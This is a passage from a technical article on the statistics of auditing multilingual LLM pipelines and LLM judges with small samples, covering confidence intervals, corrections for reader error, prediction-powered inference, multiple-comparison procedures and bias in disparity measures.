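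The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all accuracy rates, including the middling ones for which the textbook formula works best. A usable pipeline should have a low error rate, and the shortfall can be larger at low rates. With 100 people and a true error rate of 5%, the textbook interval's exact coverage is 87.7%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduces *evalstats*, a Python package that automatically chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. Arawjo gave more weight to extreme rates, simulating yes-or-no outcomes at 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. With 15 items, the textbook interval contained the true rate 69.1% of the time on average and the bootstrap 69.4%, compared with 95.6% for Wilson, 96.3% for Jeffreys and 98.6% for Clopper-Pearson. In the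 worst combination of rate and sample size, the textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time, while Wilson's coverage never fell below 90.8%.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score. The textbook interval did better there, at 84.9% with 15 items, but Wilson reached 96.1%. Arawjo recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Jeffreys performed almost identically to Wilson, and Arawjo sets it aside mainly out of a preference for a frequentist method, for consistency.

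The *evalstats* package reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, so it would give no range for S or T. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, where 15 was the size at which tests for differences had the most trouble limiting false alarms without losing the power to detect real differences. That is a reason to be cautious when comparing S with another language, but it isn't evidence that Wilson's interval fails with 12 people. The exact calculations above suggest that the interval works reasonably well at that size.

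### A study with 30 documents per language

*Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, 2026) studied whether a 2023 change in Swiss privacy law affected what websites disclose. OpenAI's GPT-5 read privacy policies in German, French, Italian and English and recorded whether each contained certain disclosures, such as the right to have data erased. To check the model, human coders labelled 120 policies, 30 in each language. Few studies publish a per-language check with intervals, and this one shows how small samples affect bootstrap intervals.

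The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the policies flagged by the model that really contain the disclosure, and recall is the share of the policies containing it that the model flags. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed policies)

Scores for most disclosures were above 0.9, where 1 means no mistakes. Nenadic and colleagues computed 95% bootstrap intervals by resampling the policies 1,000 times. They describe the intervals as generally narrow and take this as a sign that the estimates are stable.

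Some of the reported intervals are narrow for the same reason as the bootstrap interval for T. GPT-5 made no mistakes in 11 of the 32 combinations of eight items and four languages, and the reported interval for each of the 11 is 1.000 to 1.000. For example, nine of the 30 English policies mentioned the right to lodge a complaint, and the model found all nine without a false flag. With no misses in nine policies, Wilson's interval for the share of such policies the model would miss in general is 0% to 29.9%.

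Wilson's formula doesn't apply to the F1 score because F1 is not a simple proportion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* proposes a Bayesian method for F1, with a uniform prior over the four possible outcomes: correct flag, false flag, miss and correct rejection. In the paper's simulations, this method's coverage for F1 was close to the stated level, while the bootstrap's was too low. For the English complaint item, the method gives an interval of about 0.74 to 0.99. With only nine relevant policies, the prior influences the result considerably, so the lower limit is debatable, but the interval is more believable than one with no width.

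The opposite problem occurred with disclosures about automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people without human involvement. Only 15 of the 120 policies contained such a disclosure.

| Language | Policies with the disclosure | F1 score | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 30 | 0.600 | 0.000–0.889 |
| German | 4 of 30 | 0.727 | 0.286–1.000 |
| French | 4 of 30 | 0.727 | 0.333–1.000 |
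| Italian | 4 of 30 | 0.333 | 0.000–0.800 |

The Italian score is less than half the German one, but the intervals are too wide to show whether GPT-5 handles Italian worse. Nenadic and colleagues note that a single misclassification can change such a score substantially, and they advise caution about the whole category. Combining the four languages gives a narrower interval, 0.438 to 0.788, but the combined score doesn't describe any single language.

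These wide intervals are partly an artefact of the method. With three relevant policies in English, an F1 score of 0.600 means the model found all three and wrongly flagged four others. The interval reaches zero even though the model missed nothing, because about 4% of resamples leave out all three relevant policies. Those resamples have no correct flags, so their F1 is zero, and they make up more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the bottom.

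For recall, the sample size is the number of documents that contain the disclosure, which was three or four per language rather than 30. Similarly, if the health authority asks how often the pipeline drops objections to online booking, the sample size is the number of people who objected. If four of the 12 speakers of S objected and the pipeline kept all four objections, Wilson's interval for the share it drops would run from 0% to 49%.

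## When the check itself is unreliable

The intervals for S and T are calculated as if the reader who compared the pipeline's output with the original messages made no mistakes. In language A, the authority can hire two bilingual readers, have them work separately and bring in a third where they disagree. In S, it may find only one reader, who perhaps speaks a different dialect from some participants, and nobody else can check that reader's judgements.

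Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, ran into this difficulty with two West African languages, Hausa (58 million speakers) and Fongbe (2.3 million). Three people per language rated 50 translated sentences. The Fongbe evaluators rated their own speaking at 4.57 out of 5, about the same as the Hausa evaluators did, but they rated their reading at 3.0 and their writing at 2.0, compared with 4.0 and 3.5 for the Hausa evaluators. Few schools teach people to read and write Fongbe. An auditor who relies on such evaluators should probably play them the original voice messages instead of showing them transcripts.

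A second reader reveals how far the result depends on who does the reading. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each flag three of the 12 records in S, and they have two flagged records in common. They agree on 10 of the 12 records, or 83%. Two readers who each flagged a quarter of the records at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so kappa is 0.56, which is moderate agreement on the scale that Adjovi and colleagues use. If the readers had only one flagged record in common, kappa would be 0.11, or slight agreement. In T, two readers who flag nobody agree on every record, but chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

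Readers can also agree and be wrong. For example, two people from the city may misunderstand a rural idiom in the same way. To correct an error rate for readers' mistakes, the auditor needs to know how often a reader is right.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A reader's sensitivity is the probability of flagging a record that contains an error. Specificity is the probability of passing a record that contains none. If the true error rate is θ, the share of records that the reader flags will on average be:

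flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the real errors that the reader catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that researchers now apply to language models:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the reader for S has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 26.7%. That is 3.2 people with errors. On average, the reader catches 2.6 of them and falsely flags 0.4 of the other 8.8 people, for a total of three flags.

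The rate barely moves because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the rate at which they cancel exactly, which for this reader is 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25). Below 20%, the raw rate is too high on average, and above 20% it is too low. If the readers in all four languages were equally fallible, the results would be:

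| Language | Records flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% |
| M | 8% | 4% |
| S | 25% | 26.7% |
| T | 0% | −6.7% |

An error rate cannot be negative. The formula gives a negative rate here because it subtracts the 0.6 false alarms that a reader with a specificity of 0.95 would raise on average among 12 correct records, even though this reader raised none. That result is not unusual, since such a reader would pass all 12 correct records 54% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero in these cases. This removes the negative value but leaves T with the same 0% as before the correction.

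Language A's result is more worrying because all 20 errors the auditors found could be false alarms. A reader with a specificity of 0.95 would raise about that many among 400 correct records. With a specificity of 0.98, the corrected error rate would be 3.8%. When errors are rare, a small change in specificity affects the corrected rate far more than a small change in sensitivity.

The correction also applies only to rates. If the assumptions about the reader of S are right, about 2.6 of the three flagged records and about 0.6 of the nine passed records contain real errors, but the formula can't identify which ones. An authority that wants to fix individual records needs someone to read them again.

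### Adding the uncertainty about the reader

If the auditor knew the reader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, she could put the limits of the Wilson interval through the same formula. The interval for S would change from 8.9% to 53.2% into 5.2% to 64.3%. It would be a third wider because the formula divides by 0.75, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. Youden's J is zero for a reader who flags records at random, whose readings give no information about the error rate.

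In practice the auditor has to estimate both figures from records whose correct reading is already known, such as records that a panel has settled or test contributions with known answers. Suppose the reader catches 16 of 20 known errors and passes 19 of 20 correct records. The estimates are 0.80 and 0.95, but each comes from only 20 records. Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to the sampling uncertainty:

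variance of the corrected rate = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the flagged share, n is the number of people audited, θ is the corrected rate, m₀ is the number of known correct records, and m₁ is the number of known errors. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend also adds a few imaginary cases to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do, and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

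| Language | Reader always right | Sensitivity and specificity known | Both estimated from 20 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8.9–53.2% | 5.2–64.3% | 0–68.7% |
| T | 0–24.2% | 0–25.7% | 0–31.0% |

For S, more than 80% of the variance still comes from having only 12 participants. In A, with 400 participants and the same 40 test records, more than 95% of the variance would come from uncertainty about the reader's specificity. Auditing another 400 people in A would hardly narrow the interval, but adding test records would narrow it.

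Few small languages will have even 40 test records. If a panel found three real errors among the 12 records in S and the reader had caught all three, the Wilson interval for the reader's sensitivity would run from 44% to 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue, had a similar problem. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result. That also seems the better choice for S and T, with the corrected interval reported alongside.

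### Model judges across languages

A model judge is a language model instructed to do the reader's job. It can process records in all 30 languages, so it is most appealing where bilingual readers are scarce. But its sensitivity in English may be a poor guide to its sensitivity in S.

Model judges have trouble with this kind of task even without the language problem. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people in the United States each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions, including how well it represented their own view. Off-the-shelf models did the same rating task, and the correlation between their ratings and the human ones never exceeded 0.4. Part of the gap may come from differences between human raters, because only one person judged each item.

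The most direct evidence about languages comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, in which Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four evaluators were language models that rated answers from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which are trained to output a numerical score. Since the content was identical, a neutral evaluator would have given every language about the same average score. But the language models rated answers in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those in Italian, French or Spanish. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text.

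Evaluators are usually tested on whether they prefer the better of two answers, but this test did not reveal the bias. Evaluators often passed it more than 90% of the time, yet under a single pass mark the share of answers they accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For example, one reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English, which failed, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B separately and found the same pattern, with gaps of 14 to 33 points. The evaluators gave higher scores where they were less certain, but uncertainty did not explain the whole difference between languages.

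These were ratings of chatbot answers, so they don't directly measure how well a judge detects fidelity errors. But if the same leniency affects an audit, the judge will miss errors in the languages where the pipeline probably makes most of them. Suppose the true error rate is 5% in A and 25% in S. In A, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 8.75% of records on average. In S it is more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 9%. The flag rates are nearly equal, although the pipeline misrepresents people five times as often in S.

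Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges in English, Spanish and Basque on two sets of scored answers. On the set with human scores, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correlated with the human ones at 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. On the other set, an older open model, Prometheus-v1, did almost as well as GPT-5.2 in English, with a correlation of 0.83, but its correlation in Basque was only 0.27. An auditor who tested Prometheus only in English would have missed its poor performance in Basque.

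Zubiaga and colleagues improved a judge with further training, but the gains did not always carry over to other test sets. In Basque, a large model adapted to the language improved from 0.75 to 0.83 on the set that resembled its training data, but fell from 0.42 to 0.34 on the human-scored set. People scored that set by reading the English originals, and software then translated the answers, so some of the disagreement in Basque may come from poor translations. Correlation also can't detect uniform leniency, because adding one point to every Basque score would leave the correlation unchanged.

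Automatic measures can fail more badly in languages with less text. Adjovi and colleagues found that COMET, a widely used model for scoring translations, gave its highest score for Fongbe to the system that came last on word and character overlap. The language model underlying COMET was trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human judgements or established answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those used judges on text in low-resource languages. Fifteen papers relied on judges from a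 single family of models.

The survey recommends testing the judge in every language where researchers use it, with human evaluation of at least part of the data. Its checklist also includes statistical confidence estimates for each language and details of the human evaluators' language skills. The advice is sound, but the survey doesn't explain how to follow it in a language with 12 participants. Even if the judge agreed with the reader on all 12 records, Wilson's interval would still allow an error rate as high as 24%.

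### Correcting many model readings with a few human ones

A biased judge can still be useful if people read some of the same records. Suppose language M has 600 participants, of whom readers checked 100 and found eight errors. The auditors then run a model judge on all 600 records. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of readings as follows:

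1. On the 500 records that nobody read, the judge flags 50, or 10%.
2. On the 100 records that people read, the judge flags 11 and the readers flag eight, so the judge's rate is three points too high.
3. Subtracting those three points from 10% gives an estimate of 7%.

The readers must have checked a random sample. If they chose the shortest messages, the three-point correction might be wrong for the longer ones.

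A later version, PPI++, gives the judge more or less influence depending on how well it tracks the readers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

estimate = readers' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unread records − judge's rate on read records)

When λ is 1, this is the calculation above. When λ is 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is the readers' 8%. If the judge caught seven of the readers' eight errors and raised four false alarms, the best value of λ is about 0.52 and the estimate is 7.5%. The standard error falls from 2.7 percentage points to 2.0, the same as if people had read about 176 records instead of 100.

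Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023 for social scientists who label text with language models, also allows auditors to read some records more often than others. Each record gets an adjusted value:

adjusted value = judge's reading + (reader's reading − judge's reading) ÷ probability that a person reads the record

The adjustment corrects only the records that a person read and keeps the judge's label for the rest. In M, people read one record in six, so each correction counts six times. The judge flagged 61 of the 600 records and overcounted by three among the 100 that people read. The adjusted total is therefore 61 − (3 × 6) = 43 errors, or 7.2% of the 600 records. The auditors could also have people read more of the flagged records, as long as the auditors themselves set and record each record's probability of being read.

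Neither method helps in S. The reader checked all 12 records, so the probability of a human reading is 1, and the judge's reading cancels out of the formula, leaving only the reader's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that prediction-powered inference would add no information in a similar case, where the reference rater had labelled all 300 items of interest.

The methods could help in a language with many participants but few human readings. Suppose language R has 200 participants and its only reader has time for 12 records, chosen at random. The reader finds errors in three of them. The judge flags one of those three and none of the other nine, and it flags 10% of the remaining 188 records. With λ at 1, the estimate is 26.7%, close to the reader's 25%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias this estimate, because the correction comes from R's own records. But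 the 188 additional model readings reduce the standard error only from 12.5 percentage points to 11.0.

The possible gain depends on r, the correlation between the judge's and the reader's decisions. With unlimited judge readings and the best value of λ, n human readings are worth as much as n ÷ (1 − r²) human readings without the judge. At a correlation of 0.4, 12 readings are worth about 14, and at 0.6 they are worth about 19. The gain is large only with a very good judge. At 0.9, the 12 readings are worth about 63. The auditor also has to estimate λ from the same 12 records, which adds uncertainty not included in these figures.

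The interval can also be too narrow when the reader and the judge agree completely. If both flag nobody among the 12 in R, and the judge flags 5% of the other 188, the correction and its estimated standard error are both zero. The usual formula then gives an interval of about 2% to 8%. This interval has the same fault as the textbook interval for T, because 12 records without a disagreement can't show that the judge never misses an error.

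### Borrowing the correction from other languages

In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Even with unlimited readings from this judge, an auditor needs about 200 human-checked records to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. At 200 records per language, the health authority's twenty small languages would need 4,000, but they have 240 participants in total. The alternative is to measure the judge's mistakes in the larger languages and apply the same correction to the small ones.

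The argument for borrowing is strongest if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a record contains an error. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction then remains valid even when errors are more common in one set of records than in another. In experiments for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points as the true rate in the calibration data moved away from that in the target data. The auditor should borrow sensitivity and specificity, not the judge's net overcount or undercount, which changes with the true rate. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge overstates a true rate of 5% by 3.75 points but understates one of 25% by 1.25 points. Subtracting the overcount measured in A would therefore make the estimate for S worse.

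Sensitivity and specificity may differ by language, as the findings of Zhou and colleagues suggest. The lenient judge, for example, flags 9% of records in S although the true rate is 25%. Correcting that 9% with the sensitivity and specificity measured in A gives 5.3%, almost the same as the 5% in A. This estimate looks more reliable than it is because it draws on hundreds of human readings, none of which were in S.

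Fiedler studied this problem across models instead of languages, with one judge marking the answers of two models. The bias from sharing a correction grows in proportion to 1 ÷ J, so it is worst for weak judges. In one set of simulations, when the judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, the shared correction gave worse comparisons than the uncorrected scores. With real test questions, a shared correction produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Languages may differ less than the models in that study, but Fiedler's algebra applies to any two groups that share a correction.

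Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group before sharing a correction, and warns that finding no clear difference is not enough to justify sharing one. For S, this test has almost no power. If the 12 records contain three real errors, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would catch at most one about 10% of the time, so catching only one would be weak evidence against the borrowed figure. Missing all three would be strong evidence against it, but even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.30 would miss all three only 34% of the time.

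A borrowed correction would be hard to defend as the main result for S, because a person has read all 12 records. It is more useful for showing how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody can test. If the human reader's specificity is 0.95, the 25% rate for S becomes 21% with a sensitivity of 1, 27% with 0.80 and 36% with 0.60.

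## Comparing dozens of languages at once

Readers of a report on thirty languages will look for the ones with the highest error rates, and chance alone will make some of them stand out. Suppose the true rate is 5% in all twenty small languages. In a language with 12 participants, the auditors would find two or more errors about 12% of the time, so they should expect this in two or three of the twenty. They would find three or more errors, as in S, only 2% of the time in any one language. But the probability of finding that many in at least one of the twenty is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, even if the pipeline treats all twenty languages alike.

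### Procedures that limit false alarms

Suppose that before the audit, the authority set a tolerance of 5%, the highest error rate it would accept in any language. For each language, the auditors calculate a p-value, which is the probability of finding at least as many errors as they did if the true rate were exactly 5%. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence that the true rate is above the tolerance. The p-value is 0.53 for A, 0.13 for M, 0.02 for S and 1 for T. Auditors who flag every language with a p-value below 0.05 would flag S.

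A flag is a false alarm if the language's true error rate is within the tolerance. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the languages tested. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the example of eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, which together have a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). For thirty such tests, the chance would be 79%. In the authority's audit it is at most about 60%, because no cutoff for 12 people has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. The auditors must choose between flagging at two errors, which has a false alarm rate of 12%, and flagging at three, which has a rate of 2%.

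The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the languages the auditors flag. A fixed limit on this rate allows more false alarms when the auditors flag more languages.

Three standard procedures control one or other of these rates. To compare them, suppose that languages B, C and D gave stronger evidence of failure than S, and that none of the other 26 languages had a p-value below 0.1. A procedure compares each p-value with a threshold:

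| Language | Errors found | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 of 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 |
| C | 4 of 12 | 0.0022 | 0.00167 | 0.00172 | 0.00333 |
| D | 12 of 100 | 0.0043 | 0.00167 | 0.00179 | 0.00500 |
| S | 3 of 12 | 0.0196 | 0.00167 | 0.00185 | 0.00667 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, here 30, and flags every language whose p-value is at or below the result, 0.00167. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. Here the correction flags only B.

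Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer languages. The auditors sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 30, the next with 0.05 ÷ 29, and so on. They flag each language until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then stop. B's p-value is below its threshold and C's is above, so Holm also flags only B. The gain over Bonferroni is small unless Holm flags many languages. Holm would flag C only if it had already flagged eight others.

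Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate. The auditors compare the smallest p-value with a threshold of 1 × 0.05 ÷ 30, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 30, and so on. They find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flag that language and every language with a smaller p-value. Here that language is D, so they flag B, C and D. If C had a p-value of 0.004, it would miss its threshold of 0.00333, but the auditors would still flag it because D meets its threshold.

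The threshold doesn't reach 0.02 until twelfth place, so the procedure would flag S only if it flagged at least 12 languages in all. Three errors among 12 people would count as a finding in an audit where many other languages failed, but not in this one. The procedure works this way because one extra false alarm matters less in a long list of real failures. The 5% is an average over many audits. In a single audit with three flags, the share of false alarms can only be zero, a third, two thirds or all.

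### What correction costs in missed failures

Power is the probability of flagging a language whose true rate really is above the tolerance. For a language with 12 participants, it depends on how many errors the auditors require:

| Errors needed for a flag | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 5% | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 35% |
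| 5 | 0.02% | 16% |

Without correction, three errors are enough for a significant result, and the auditors would detect a true error rate of 25% about 61% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for thirty languages, they need five errors, because the p-value for four is just above the threshold, and power falls to 16%. If they corrected only for the twenty small languages, the threshold would rise to 0.0025, four errors would be enough, and power would be 35%. Since this choice affects the power of the test but not the quality of the pipeline, the auditors should decide which languages to include in the correction before they see the results.

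Suppose four of the 20 languages with few participants have a true error rate of 25% and the other 16 have a rate of 5%. On average, uncorrected tests would flag 2.4 of the four high-error languages and raise 0.3 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction for 30 languages would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would flag only 0.6 of the four high-error languages on average and miss all four in half the audits.

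More participants would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 25%, the auditors need 16 people per language without correction and 35 with a Bonferroni correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also widens the intervals. For all thirty intervals to contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, each one needs a confidence level of 99.83%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for S then widens from 5.5–57.2% to 1.6–72.6%, and the upper limit for T rises from 26.5% to 44.6%. Wilson's interval is a poor choice at this confidence level because its normal approximation is unreliable so far into the tails. Its lower limit for S would be about 5.1%, just above the tolerance, although the exact test with the same correction does not flag S.

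Corrections less conservative than Bonferroni's offer little here. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for simultaneous intervals, but for thirty languages its threshold is 0.00171, barely above Bonferroni's. Arawjo also found that the Romano-Wolf procedure performs well for p-values. It gains power from correlations between tests, which are strong when several models answer the same questions. In the authority's audit, each language has different participants, so the tests have little correlation.

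### Whether an audit should correct at all

Those who would always correct for multiple comparisons argue from how the authority uses the report. The authority sees thirty results and acts on whichever look bad, and any of them could look bad by chance. False alarms also do harm, since the authority might abandon a tool that works in S and spend money on translators that speakers of another language need. If both premises hold, the auditors should limit the probability that the report contains at least one false alarm.

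Critics object to the last step. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) describes it as a fallacy to use family-based error rates to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses. A resident who asks whether the pipeline fails speakers of S isn't asking about the other 29 languages. If the true error rate in S were 5%, the probability of three or more errors there would be 2%, however many languages the auditors tested. The objection is sound if someone asked about S before the audit, but not if the authority noticed S because it had the most errors. In that case, the relevant probability is the 33% chance that at least one small language would have that many errors.

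Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, correct for multiple comparisons more strictly when certifying that a model performs adequately for a group than when flagging a group for which it performs badly. They control the family-wise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. An audit meant to find failures could go further and leave its flags uncorrected.

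The best threshold for flagging a language depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that, of 1,000 languages with few participants, 100 have a true error rate of 25% and the rest have a rate of 5%. Auditors who flag a language at three errors instead of five would catch 45 more failures and raise 17 more false alarms. That is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than 2.6 times as bad as a missed failure. Flagging at two errors would catch another 23 failures but add 89 false alarms, so a missed failure would have to be nearly four times as bad as a false alarm to justify it.

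In practice, though, these harms are hard to keep separate. The auditors may call a flag on S a lead to investigate, but a newspaper will report that the tool fails speakers of S. Investigating every flag also takes time from bilingual readers, who are scarce. And the calculation assumes that one language in ten fails. If only one in fifty did, flagging at three errors instead of five would be worthwhile only if a missed failure were at least twice as harmful as a false alarm.

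For the same reason, auditors need a strict correction when they certify languages. Showing that one language's error rate is below 5% takes 59 error-free records. With a Bonferroni correction for thirty certificates, it takes 125, far more than any of the twenty small languages has.

Gelman and colleagues reject the framework of false alarms. They argue that true differences between groups are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have no reason to test whether they are. In their view, researchers should worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly overstating its size. They also argue that comparisons go wrong because each group's estimate is made without using data from the other groups. They recommend a hierarchical model, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, whereas classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals.

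Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied less than the error in measuring them. Uncorrected comparisons between pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. With a hierarchical model, these figures were 5% and 89%. Another example compared average mathematics scores in US states. The true differences there were large, and the hierarchical model supported more confident comparisons than a correction based on the false discovery rate.

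The simulations favoured the model because the true effects followed a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Only 0.5% of the model's comparisons were significant, compared with 7% of uncorrected comparisons, so it produced about a tenth as many correct claims. The first premise is also weaker in an audit. A language with a true rate of 3% is within a tolerance of 5%, so a false alarm is possible even if no two languages have exactly the same rate. Gelman and colleagues accept that classical correction may be reasonable when true differences are tiny, as in a claim that attractive parents have more daughters.

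*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) raises another objection, that Bayesian estimates of fairness may be more accurate than simple ones but do not permit the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. This matters mainly if a supplier disputes the findings, since a credible interval also shows how high an error rate might be. The more serious worry is that pulling S's estimate towards those of the other languages could hide a real failure if S does not resemble them.

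The case for using Bonferroni to flag languages seems weak in an audit like the authority's, because it would miss five out of six small languages with a true error rate of 25%. The auditors could treat three errors in a small language as a reason to investigate, and they could control the false discovery rate in any list of failing languages they publish. Certificates should meet the stricter standard, since nobody is likely to recheck a language that an audit has declared safe.

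### The worst language and the widest gap

Correction affects which languages the auditors flag, but it does not make the observed rates more accurate. If all twenty small languages had a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate would average 19%. A second audit of the worst language, with 12 new speakers, would find a rate of 5% on average. The authority might then credit an engineer's repair for a drop that would have happened anyway.

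The same exaggeration affects languages with real failures. If a small language has a true error rate of 15% and the auditors flag it when they find three or more errors, they will flag it 26% of the time. In those cases the observed rate will average 29%, nearly twice the true rate, because only results that happen to be too high reach the cutoff. Data collected after the flag do not have this bias.

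Languages with few participants tend to appear at both ends of the list because their observed rates vary most. If all thirty languages had a true rate of 5%, one of these languages would have the highest observed rate more than nine times in ten, and at least one would almost certainly have no errors. An authority that looked for lessons in the languages with the lowest rates would therefore be studying results that were mostly due to chance.

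Many reports summarise inequality as the gap between the best and worst groups. In the authority's consultation, the gap between S and T is 25 percentage points. If the true rate were 5% in every language and each had 12 participants, the average gap would be:

| Number of languages | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13 points |
| 10 | 16 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 60 | 24 points |

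Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for six measures of disparity, including the gap between best and worst, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance across groups. They split 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150, and compared the measured disparity with the true one. All six measures were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups, even when every group had the same true performance. A company that compared 15 age groups with 40 languages could wrongly conclude that its model performed less equally across languages than across age groups.

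Part of the growth in that simulation came from group size, since dividing 5,000 people into more groups leaves fewer in each. Every language in the table above has 12 participants, so the growth there comes only from having more chances of an extreme result. Lum and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold when group sizes are unequal. A few tiny groups can produce more bias than many large ones.

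For the variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact formula. On average:

observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

With 12 participants per language and a true rate of 5%, each language's observed rate has a sampling variance of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 12, or about 0.004. The observed rates would therefore have a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points even if the pipeline treated all the languages identically. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance from the observed variance between languages corrects for this, and a negative result is reported as zero. Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance for each group as p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n. With 12 people, this estimate is too low by a twelfth on average, which dividing by 11 instead of 12 corrects.

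An ordinary bootstrap interval does not work for the corrected variance, because resampling the participants adds a second round of chance variation and the correction removes only one. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, the nominal 95% interval never contained the true variance of zero. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" version that subtracts both rounds, and its intervals contained the true variance 93% to 99.7% of the time.

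They also applied the method to a model that uses US census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The model's ability to identify high earners appeared to differ by race and age under the uncorrected intervals, but the double-corrected intervals included zero, so chance could account for the differences.

A large gap between languages can still be real. Zhou and colleagues found a 43-point gap between the highest and lowest of 23 languages in the share of answers that evaluators accepted. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because scores differed significantly between languages for all eight evaluators. But 43 points was the largest gap across several models and test sets, so a typical gap was presumably smaller.

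### Ranks

A ranking shows the order of the languages but not the size of the differences between them, and chance can easily change that order. Suppose one of twenty languages with few participants has a true error rate of 25% and the others have a rate of 5%. That language would have the highest observed rate on its own only 54% of the time. It would tie for highest 23% of the time, and another language would have a higher rate the remaining 23% of the time.

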